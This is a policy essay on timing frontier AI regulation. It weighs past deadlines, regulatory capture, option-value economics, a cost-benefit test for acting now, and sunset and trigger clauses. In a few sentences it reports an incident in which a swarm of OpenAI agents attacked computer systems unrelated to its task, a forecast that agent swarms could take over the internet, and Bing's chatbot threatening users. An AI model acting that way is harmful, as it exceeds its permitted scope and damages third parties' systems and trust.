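Many of the slower measures need information and staff that governments could start to acquire now. A regulator can't enforce a 60-day wait unless it knows when training ended and what the company did with the model afterwards. Officials who want to block a model need engineers who can explain to a judge why it is dangerous. Governments that start hiring only after a law passes add months to the policy lag.

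Agencies can hire without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Britain needed no new statute in 2023 to set up the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the institute published its first test results the following May. The US government's testing center, CAISI, could hire more people if it had the money. Governments will struggle to match the salaries developers pay, but they can offer temporary posts to researchers who plan to return to industry. Those researchers may be reluctant to offend a future employer, so agencies also need permanent staff.

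Congressional committees could start in January by asking each developer when its staff first used each of its recent models. Meanwhile, agencies could keep a second AI supplier ready for important work, which would make it easier for officials to enforce a later law against the first supplier.

Amodei wrote in June that disclosure laws like SB 53 were partly meant to preserve options and provide evidence for stricter rules. They can do so only if later lawmakers can act on the evidence. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then have strengthened the rules. A modest law that agencies and states could build on would be safer than a somewhat stronger one that only Congress could change.

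## Who says time is short, and how earlier deadlines fared

Since 2023, company leaders, campaigners and journalists have warned that governments are running out of time to act on AI. Some gave dates, a few of which have passed. For each of those, we can ask separately whether AI improved as predicted, whether governments acted, and whether developers became harder to control. A deadline that passes without disaster can still have mattered if the remaining measures cost more or achieve less.

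### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The companies didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. GPT-4, released the same month, remained the highest-scoring public model for almost a year, so a pause would have ended months before a better model was released.

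Amodei now wants to slow AI down but thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that researchers could not have used the time well because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the alignment of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He ran one of the companies that would have had to stop, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his argument about research is plausible.

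It is less convincing for governments, which could have used the time to hire experts and decide what companies should report. Britain did some of this anyway when it set up its AI taskforce that year. But six months would not have been enough to pass a law, since even California and New York needed nearly two years to put theirs into force.

The developers' power did not become entrenched either. OpenAI had a long lead in 2023, but Anthropic and Google have both since overtaken it. The date was too early as a deadline for preventing disaster.

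### Eighteen months from October 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act "in the next eighteen months", which gave them until April 2026. It warned that the window for preventing risks was "closing fast" because models were improving so quickly. In one year, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, had risen from 2 to 49 percent. On the hardest part of GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, the best score had risen from 39 to 77 percent in ten months, close to human experts' 81 percent.

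Anthropic also repeated a warning from about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks within two to three years, in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That meant some time between late 2025 and late 2026.

Anthropic's forecast about cyberattacks was right, since hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic built that model itself. Its forecast about weapons looks too early. In June 2026, only a few months before the forecast's deadline, Amodei still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

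Governments did part of what Anthropic wanted. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied before the deadline. California, New York and, in early 2026, Illinois passed disclosure laws, Anthropic's first request. The states did much less to push companies toward safety practices that work, which Anthropic had also wanted. Congress passed nothing major, as Anthropic had feared when it suggested the states as a backstop.

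Anthropic warned about misuse and accidents and made no forecast about developers' power. Yet delay may have hurt governments most in this area. Leading the Future began campaigning against strict state rules in August 2025. Legislators who acted before then would have faced less organized opposition, though opposition was already strong enough in September 2024 for California's governor to veto a tougher bill.

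Testing new models before release also became less useful in 2026. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, so testing can no longer keep that ability from attackers. An American law passed in 2024 probably wouldn't have prevented this, because Kimi's developer is Chinese.

### Deadlines that have not arrived

In June 2026 Amodei worried that early government actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. He expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if existing trends continued for another year or two. That means between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

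The policy half of his claim, "at least a year", was if anything too optimistic. He wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, and the earliest realistic date for a federal law is about the end of 2027, 18 months after he wrote. He also thought policymakers were unusually open to acting and might move much faster than usual. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that the eleven weeks after his September appeal for slower progress brought no new laws and no real enforcement. Eleven weeks is a short time for any legislature, though most of them fell in an election season when AI was a major issue.

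In June, Amodei advised against going beyond testing and security rules before the dangers required it. By September, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He cited much faster improvement in AI since the summer and an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Changing his mind may have been sensible, but a legislature that had adopted his June proposals immediately would have been behind his recommendations within three months.

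His warnings about power are harder to check because they have no dates. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. In June he wrote that AI would "soon" be too capable to entrust fully to companies or governments. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that Anthropic, at least, had not reached that level of power by October.

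Some newer warnings have deadlines in 2027. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. We can check this between March and September 2027, although "could be capable" means that the absence of an attack wouldn't necessarily prove him wrong. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that without action the chances of a worst-case outcome would "explode, likely early next year". He attributed this to almost everyone he talks to privately who truly understands AI. This is hard to check because we can't observe the probability directly, and we can't look up the track records of unnamed sources. The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check because it has a year in its title, but its dates have since been revised, so the original and the revisions need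 separate scores.

### The charge of regulatory capture

An industry that shapes its own regulation can benefit even from strict rules. Such rules can help the largest companies if complying costs every company about the same amount.

Suppose a law requires every AI model to pass a test that costs $5 million. A developer with one family of models and $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.01 percent of that revenue on the test. A company that sells 40 custom models, each earning $2 million a year, would have to spend $200 million on tests with only $80 million in yearly revenue, and would have to close. If losing such competitors let the large developer charge 1 percent more, it would gain $500 million a year after spending $5 million on the test.

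David Sacks made this argument against the developers' November appeals, writing that big labs can absorb fixed costs "especially when their product is a single model family". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had told the two companies in September that they were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and of demanding an approval process that would replace product liability.

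Product liability makes a company pay for the harm its products cause. It is less open to this kind of capture because the cost depends mostly on the harm, although a single large claim could still ruin a small company. Constantin reports that the EU will also extend strict product liability to standalone software from December 9, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless. But liability does little about entrenchment, because a developer can build up a long lead, or make a ministry dependent on its models, without injuring anyone who could sue.

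Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, worries more about who writes AI rules than about what they cost. In September he criticized people close to OpenAI and Anthropic for funding groups that campaign for stricter regulation, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* He called what the two companies were pushing "very dangerous" and said he didn't want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy".

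### Replies to the charge

Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should exempt companies that aren't working at the frontier. Anthropic's draft bill fits this position badly because it set the threshold for a frontier model far below today's leading models. The threshold was 10^25 training calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), while leading models use about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

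Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and a fixed threshold does tend to cover more companies over time. A startup that trains with 10^24 calculations today and doubles its computing power every year would cross the threshold in a little over three years, when it might be even further behind the frontier. But Sacks also said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. This part of the dispute is therefore about where to set the threshold, which legislators can raise or combine with a revenue threshold, as California did.

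Developers can also point to sacrifices they have made that no law required. Besides delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks, Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule, VandeHei and Allen report. That is a real sacrifice because record-setting models typically stay in first place for only about seven weeks. Such delays also hurt a leader more than a startup. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, though this is his own account.

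Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic went public two months later. Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when he made them. This is partly right, but a slowdown that applied to every developer would also shrink Anthropic's advantage.

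Many people with no money in AI companies, including most voters, also want regulation, but not necessarily the developers' version. Karpf supports regulation but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao reject the companies' request for an antitrust exemption but still want some structure for safety talks. Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Independent support is therefore good evidence that rules are needed, though it is only weak evidence for any particular bill.

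Outside evaluators could also lose their independence. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work for $80,000 would probably soon apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders paid evaluators as much as its own staff, the evaluators would depend on people with a stake in the company.

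Sacks also doubts that METR, the best-known evaluator, is independent, so critics who disagree about regulation share this doubt. METR has publicly criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports, which suggests it is willing to offend the company. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's October evidence the public could see. Publicly paid evaluators with a legal right to publish would be much harder to capture.

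### Who gains from delay

A company can gain a lot by delaying a rule, even if it never defeats the rule. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $250 million a year, or half a percent of its $50 billion revenue. The developer could spend $100 million on campaigns that postponed the rule by one year and still be $150 million better off. Investors in chips and data centers have a similar reason to oppose anything that slows construction.

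Some of the people who call for limits have also helped to delay them. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, for example, backs Leading the Future and also joined Altman's call for shared limits on superintelligence. Opposing many different state laws is consistent with supporting one common limit, but state laws already exist and a federal limit may be years away, so for now this position means fewer rules. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law before he supported the general direction of Amodei's September appeal.

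Lonsdale has financial interests on both sides. He told the same audience that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. His shares would gain value if strict rules kept competitors out, so his criticism goes partly against his own interest, which makes it more credible. But he also founded 8VC, an investment firm that backs other technology companies, some of which might have to comply with the rules or pay more for AI. Sacks advises a president who opposes mandatory rules and who benefits politically from the growth that AI investment brings.

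There are also honest reasons to wait. Amodei says that when Anthropic sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's own list. This argument is more persuasive coming from Amodei than from an investor, because he usually argues for acting sooner.

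People who recommend waiting rarely say how long to wait or what would change their minds, which makes their record easier to defend. The assumption of 2023 and 2024 that AI was an ordinary consumer technology and that a hands-off approach would be enough deserves checking as much as Anthropic's forecasts do. AI's hacking abilities in 2026 are at least as strong evidence against that assumption as the absence of biological attacks is against Anthropic's forecasts.

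### How much weight a warning deserves

A warning is strong evidence if the person giving it would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. We can write this as

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a danger is near. A company that benefits from sounding alarmed might give a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. Its warning multiplies the odds by 1.5, raising the legislator's estimate to 27 percent. An employee who would lose money if the company stopped might speak up 50 percent of the time if the danger is real but only 10 percent of the time if it isn't. That warning multiplies the original odds by five, raising the estimate to 56 percent. These percentages are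 invented, but they show why a self-interested warning deserves some weight and the same warning from someone with more to lose deserves much more. The same calculation applies to an investor who says there is nothing to worry about.

On November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits or a global pact, but they have similar interests and react to one another, so their statements aren't three independent warnings. Reports from inside the companies may be more informative. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. We don't know how many employees hold these views, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic.

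Two or three expired deadlines are too few to establish anyone's reliability. They do suggest trusting developers more about what their models will soon be able to do than about which rules to adopt. Developers have inside knowledge of their models, and Anthropic has been right about capabilities at least once, but they have the most to gain from the choice of rules. A legislator could take Anthropic's forecast about agent swarms seriously enough to demand the test results behind it, and still have someone else decide which companies the law covers and who pays the evaluators.

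## When to act before the evidence is settled

A legislator who finds a warning credible but unproven can pass a law now or wait for better evidence. Waiting is a mistake if developers become entrenched in the meantime, but so is passing a law that does harm and can't be repealed. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first mainly in decisions about land.

### The option value of waiting

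Henry proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. His example was a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Arrow and Fisher developed the same idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more is called the option value of waiting.

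Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Suppose a government can build a road through a forest now, or leave the forest alone and decide again in ten years. By then the road will be worth 60. The forest will be worth 100 if people have come to value it and nothing if they haven't, with equal chances. A government that waits can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and build the road if it isn't, which is worth 80 on average. That is 20 more than the road alone, a gain that a planner would miss by comparing only the road's 60 with the forest's average of 50. The government should therefore build now only if ten extra years of the road are worth at least 20 more than ten extra years of the forest.

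In general, if F and R are the later values of the forest and the road,

option value = average of max(F, R) − max(average F, average R)

The value of learning more before choosing is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can do at least as well as someone who chooses before. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it falls to zero if the government learns nothing while it waits.

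In the forest example, waiting means nobody cuts down the trees. In AI policy, "wait and see" usually means the government does nothing while developers carry on, which is more like studying the forest during construction. If entrenchment can't be undone, the theory favors restraining developers until governments know more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly finds, for the technology itself, that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its dangers. It also finds that faster growth can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the damage is large and rises with productivity.

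However, rules can also be hard to undo. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that environmental damage may be permanent, which favors acting early, but that companies may be unable to recover the money they spend to comply with a rule, which favors waiting. The economist Charles Sims gives political inflexibility as another reason to wait, and says the reasons to wait often matter more than permanent damage. An AI law could become politically inflexible if the companies that had already paid to comply wanted to keep it as a barrier to newcomers.

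In Pindyck's basic model, pollution builds up gradually and the harm from each unit changes unpredictably. Uncertainty multiplies the level of harm at which the government should act by γ/(γ − 1), where γ shrinks as uncertainty grows. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no trend in the harm and yearly swings of about 20 percent, γ is 2. The government should then wait until the harm is twice the level ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require.

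A sudden point of no return can reverse that advice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best for climate policy if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point could arrive soon. Customers' dependence on developers resembles the first case, because it takes years to build and shows up in prices and contracts. Automated AI research resembles the second, because a lead could grow within months and outsiders learn about it slowly when developers keep the best data secret.

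Companies face a similar choice about when to adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) notes that a delay counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, can lose only a limited amount and will have a meaningful decision to make. Congress may not meet these conditions. For example, if the president would veto any AI law until 2029, legislators who waited until 2028 would have more information but still no meaningful decision to make.

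### A test for acting now

We can turn these ideas into a rough test. A government can adopt a measure now or reconsider it in, say, two years. Let q be the chance that the policy window closes in the meantime, so that the measure would work if adopted now but not later. Let D be the expected loss if the window closes before the government has acted, and e the share of D that the measure would prevent. Let K be the cost of the measure until the next decision, s the chance that the measure turns out to be a bad rule that nobody can repeal, and B the lasting cost of such a rule.

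expected cost of waiting = q × D

expected cost of acting now = q × (1 − e) × D + K + s × B

If the window stays open, the government can still choose the measure later, so waiting loses nothing. Acting now is therefore cheaper if

q × e × D > K + s × B

In an invented example where q is 5 percent, e is 20 percent and D is $1,000 billion, acting now prevents an expected loss of $10 billion. If K is $4 billion, s is 30 percent and B is $30 billion, acting costs $13 billion ($4 billion plus $9 billion), so the government should wait.

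A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, could change the answer. If the clause cuts the chance of a permanent bad rule from 30 to 10 percent, the expected loss from acting is 4 + 3 = 7. That is less than the expected loss of 10 from waiting, so the government should act.

The answer depends heavily on q and D, which are the hardest numbers to estimate. The table shows the expected loss that acting now would prevent, with e still at 20 percent. The government should act if that loss is more than 13, or more than 7 with a sunset clause.

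| Chance that the window closes (q) | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.2: wait | 2: wait | 20: act |
| 5 percent | 1: wait | 10: act only with a sunset clause | 100: act |
| 20 percent | 4: wait | 40: act | 400: act |

With D at 1,000 and no sunset clause, the answer changes when q reaches 6.5 percent. Nobody can tell a 5 percent chance of entrenchment from a 6.5 percent chance, so the test can't settle close cases. It is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two legislators who put q at 1 percent and 20 percent will disagree about this measure no matter how carefully they estimate its costs.

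The time until the next decision also affects q. If the window has a 2.5 percent chance of closing each year, q is about 5 percent when the next decision is two years away and almost 10 percent when it is four years away. The longer wait raises the expected loss prevented from 10 to about 19, so the government should act even without a sunset clause. A legislature that rarely gets a chance to pass AI laws should therefore act on weaker evidence than one that can pass them every year.

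Low-cost measures pass the test more easily. Suppose a duty to report on internal models prevents 5 percent of the loss, costs 0.5, and has a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent nuisance that costs a further 2. If q is 5 percent and D is 1,000, the duty prevents an expected loss of 2.5 at an expected cost of 0.7. It would still be worth adopting if D were only 300.

### When the loss is enormous

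Some people think that permanent rule by one company or dictator would be so bad that D should be millions of times larger than for an ordinary economic loss. Almost any measure then passes the test. If D is 1 million, a one-in-10,000 chance that the window closes is enough to justify the original measure, because 0.0001 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 20. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

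The same reasoning can also favor waiting, because the comparison should count an enormous D for both acting and waiting, or for neither. For example, a law that lets officials stop an AI company's research could help a president seize power. If the law adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss as large as D, the expected loss from acting rises by 100, and the government should wait.

It is sensible to repeat the calculation with D a tenth as large. If the measure still passes, its supporters don't need to settle how bad permanent entrenchment would be. If it fails, they should be able to describe how the window would close and what early signs they would expect. This check keeps D, the least certain number in the test, from deciding the result by itself. It doesn't show that a small chance of an enormous loss should be ignored.

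### What hasty laws have cost

Deliberation can improve a law as well as delay it. It gives legislators time to hear from the people the law will affect, and the losing side is more likely to accept a result that followed a fair debate. Careful analysis also helps a rule survive in court. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholders' rights because the agency had not properly analyzed the rule's costs and benefits.

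The law professor Roberta Romano uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as an example of hasty lawmaking. Congress passed the act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, shortly before midterm elections. Romano (2005) argues in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that its corporate governance rules were mostly old proposals with little connection to Enron's collapse, and that legislators overlooked or ignored existing research suggesting the rules wouldn't work. Bills in both chambers would have made companies disclose loans to their executives, but senators changed this to a ban without floor debate.

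Congress was slow to correct the law. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) notes that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from having outside auditors check their financial controls. It also took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933. These delays suggest that s, the chance of being stuck with a bad rule, can be high.

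Romano is not a neutral judge, because she also doubts that the federal securities laws of the 1930s have been worth their cost. Her own evidence shows that slow, expert rulemaking can fail too, so time to deliberate is most useful when someone uses it to look for flaws in a proposal. Banking regulators spent six years negotiating the Basel II international capital rules, with little media pressure. In her view, the Basel rules helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets.

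The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for some of its surveillance powers. Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, praises the expiry date because it made Congress and the president reconsider those powers in a calmer atmosphere. The results were mixed. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, and it repeatedly renewed the other two, including a power to demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government had been using that power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the power itself lapsed in 2020 when the two chambers couldn't agree on a renewal.

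The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but for years the public and many legislators lacked the information they needed to judge the law. An AI law with an expiry date could have the same problem if only the developers knew how well it was working.

### Regulatory debt

Quick fixes can also make later laws harder to write. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, borrow the idea of "technical debt" from programmers, who build it up when they take shortcuts to finish software on time. Each new feature then takes more work to add, until the programmers have to stop and rebuild the software. Governments build up regulatory debt when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

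Their clearest example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government acted quickly, but it set no public standard for future cases, and companies learned that they could negotiate an end to restrictions.

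Ramzanali and Lenhart make a similar objection to a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised. Hassabis wants an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under the SEC's supervision. An AI version could start sooner than a government agency, but it would have no comparable laws to enforce and no agency supervising it.

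This is a good argument against improvised measures but a weak one for doing nothing. Delay creates regulatory debt too, because when Congress passes no law, officials facing an urgent problem have to use whatever old powers they can find. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now. They also want Congress to create an expert agency and deal with older problems such as data collection and the power of the big technology companies. That would take years, so a narrow law should allow the agency to take over its duties later.

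### How much evidence is enough

In 2024 opponents of California's first frontier AI bill argued that it addressed dangers nobody had observed. The news site Transformer noticed a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law that misunderstands the risks may do more harm than good. They recommended studying marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

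Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records could be used against them in court. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good safety record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986.

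Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco companies used demands for proof to delay regulation in the 1960s, as opponents of climate policy did later. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regret his part in this and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement, including a Meta vice president, had ties to AI or technology companies that the statement didn't list. Those ties are a reason to check the signatories' argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

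The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2024 statement also called for more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and an early warning system. In 2025 the group went further and recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. It acknowledged that the tobacco industry had misused uncertainty, and it urged governments to help produce the evidence they lacked. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with AI. But they say it is a reason to adopt rules on how developers work, such as requirements to keep records and report incidents, because these rules produce knowledge.

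They list 15 such measures and consider the downside of registering large models "practically negligible". That may be true of registration alone, but all 15 measures together could be a burden, and Congress could use weak federal disclosure rules as an excuse to block stronger state ones. State laws have since introduced several of the measures, and Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. But the United States still largely lacks two that would help address entrenchment: registering models used only internally and reporting computing power.

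A high standard of proof is particularly unsuited to entrenchment, because the conclusive evidence might be a developer defeating the law meant to stop it. Doctors studying smoking could count deaths and had more cases each year, whereas a developer becomes entrenched only once. Governments will have to rely on indirect signs, such as a growing lead or customers who can't switch. They should still demand strong evidence before breaking up a company or stopping its research, because those measures are expensive and difficult to reverse. Disclosure rules require much less evidence, since the disclosures would be useful even if they revealed nothing alarming.

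### Laws that expire

Romano recommends that laws passed in a crisis expire after five or six years unless legislators renew them. By then, legislators should know more about the crisis and the law's effects. She also recommends small experiments that they can learn from. State AI laws already provide some. Illinois is requiring audits, while California will designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. Congress could compare the results if it doesn't override the state laws first.

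Few states have built in such a review. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, complains that many of their AI laws and bills have no sunset clause and too little support for measuring whether they work. For example, some legislators want chatbot companions to remind users as often as every hour that they are talking to AI, but users might learn to ignore the reminders. A state could test this cheaply by requiring different intervals and comparing the results.

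The law professor John Coffee objects that the regulated industry will capture the review. Crisis laws pass because the public is paying attention, and by the expiry date only the industry may still care. Romano answers that American states have long experience with such reviews. In the 1970s, 35 legislatures passed laws requiring them for state agencies. Studies found that the reviews improved how agencies worked and led to the closure of some minor agencies, but many states later lost interest because of the time and cost. She concedes that the research is limited and mostly qualitative.

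Coffee's objection is stronger for AI developers than for banks, because developers may be much more powerful by the time a law expires. Repealing a permanent law takes majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, but a company can defeat an expiring law by blocking its renewal in one chamber. In the earlier example, the sunset clause made acting worthwhile by lowering s. Acting would stop being worthwhile if the risk of early expiry also lowered e, the share of the loss prevented, from 20 percent to below 14 percent.

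A law that expires after five years does little to correct mistakes quickly, but one that expires after two may lapse before regulators have learned anything. Legislators could make the duty to report permanent and let only the more intrusive powers expire, such as the power to stop internal deployment. They could also guarantee a vote on renewal, so that a committee chair couldn't let the law lapse by ignoring the renewal bill.

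### Laws that wait for a signal

A trigger clause brings a rule into force only when a stated event or measurement occurs. The legislature does its slowest work in advance, and companies avoid most of the cost if the danger never appears. In the test, a trigger lowers both K and s. If the trigger has a 25 percent chance of being met, the original measure's expected costs fall from 13 to 3.25. If the trigger is met in only half of the dangerous cases, acting now prevents an expected loss of 5 instead of 10. The law is still worth passing, because 5 is more than 3.25.

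A trigger can fail because its measurement becomes outdated. Since 1970, federal law has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. The original trigger counted people receiving benefits, but by the 1990–91 recession a smaller share of unemployed people received them, so few states met the trigger and Congress had to pass an emergency extension. A threshold based on training computation or pretraining loss could become outdated much faster, because developers keep finding other ways to improve their models.

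Developers also control most of the measurements, and a company close to a threshold would have good reason to delay a test. Reporting could also make the rule start five months late, if companies report every three months and officials need two more months to check the figures. That delay hardly matters at today's pace of adoption, but if software efficiency doubled every month, it would rise 32-fold in that time.

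Several triggers would be harder to avoid than one. A law could require closer inspection when a company stays first on independent tests for a year, when its best internal model goes unreleased for more than six months, or when AI systems use most of its research computing power. False alarms would be tolerable if the only immediate result were an inspection. A trigger that stopped a company's research would need better evidence and a quick appeals process.

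If-then commitments are more flexible. A company or government announces in advance what it will do if a particular danger appears. Bommasani and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matches possible conditions to responses. People who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could still agree on what to do if it did. Agreeing in advance would also make it harder for those who recommend waiting to keep asking for more evidence. Casper and colleagues call the plan's milestones "unworkably vague", and it does need specific thresholds, dates and named officials to be useful.

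The main weakness of an if-then commitment is that nobody has to keep it. A company can revise its promise when a rival overtakes it, and a new government can ignore the last one's plan. Before the condition occurs, legislators can fix part of this by putting the response into law and giving the agency the staff and money to carry it out. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but a company that wanted to escape it would need legislators to vote publicly for repeal.
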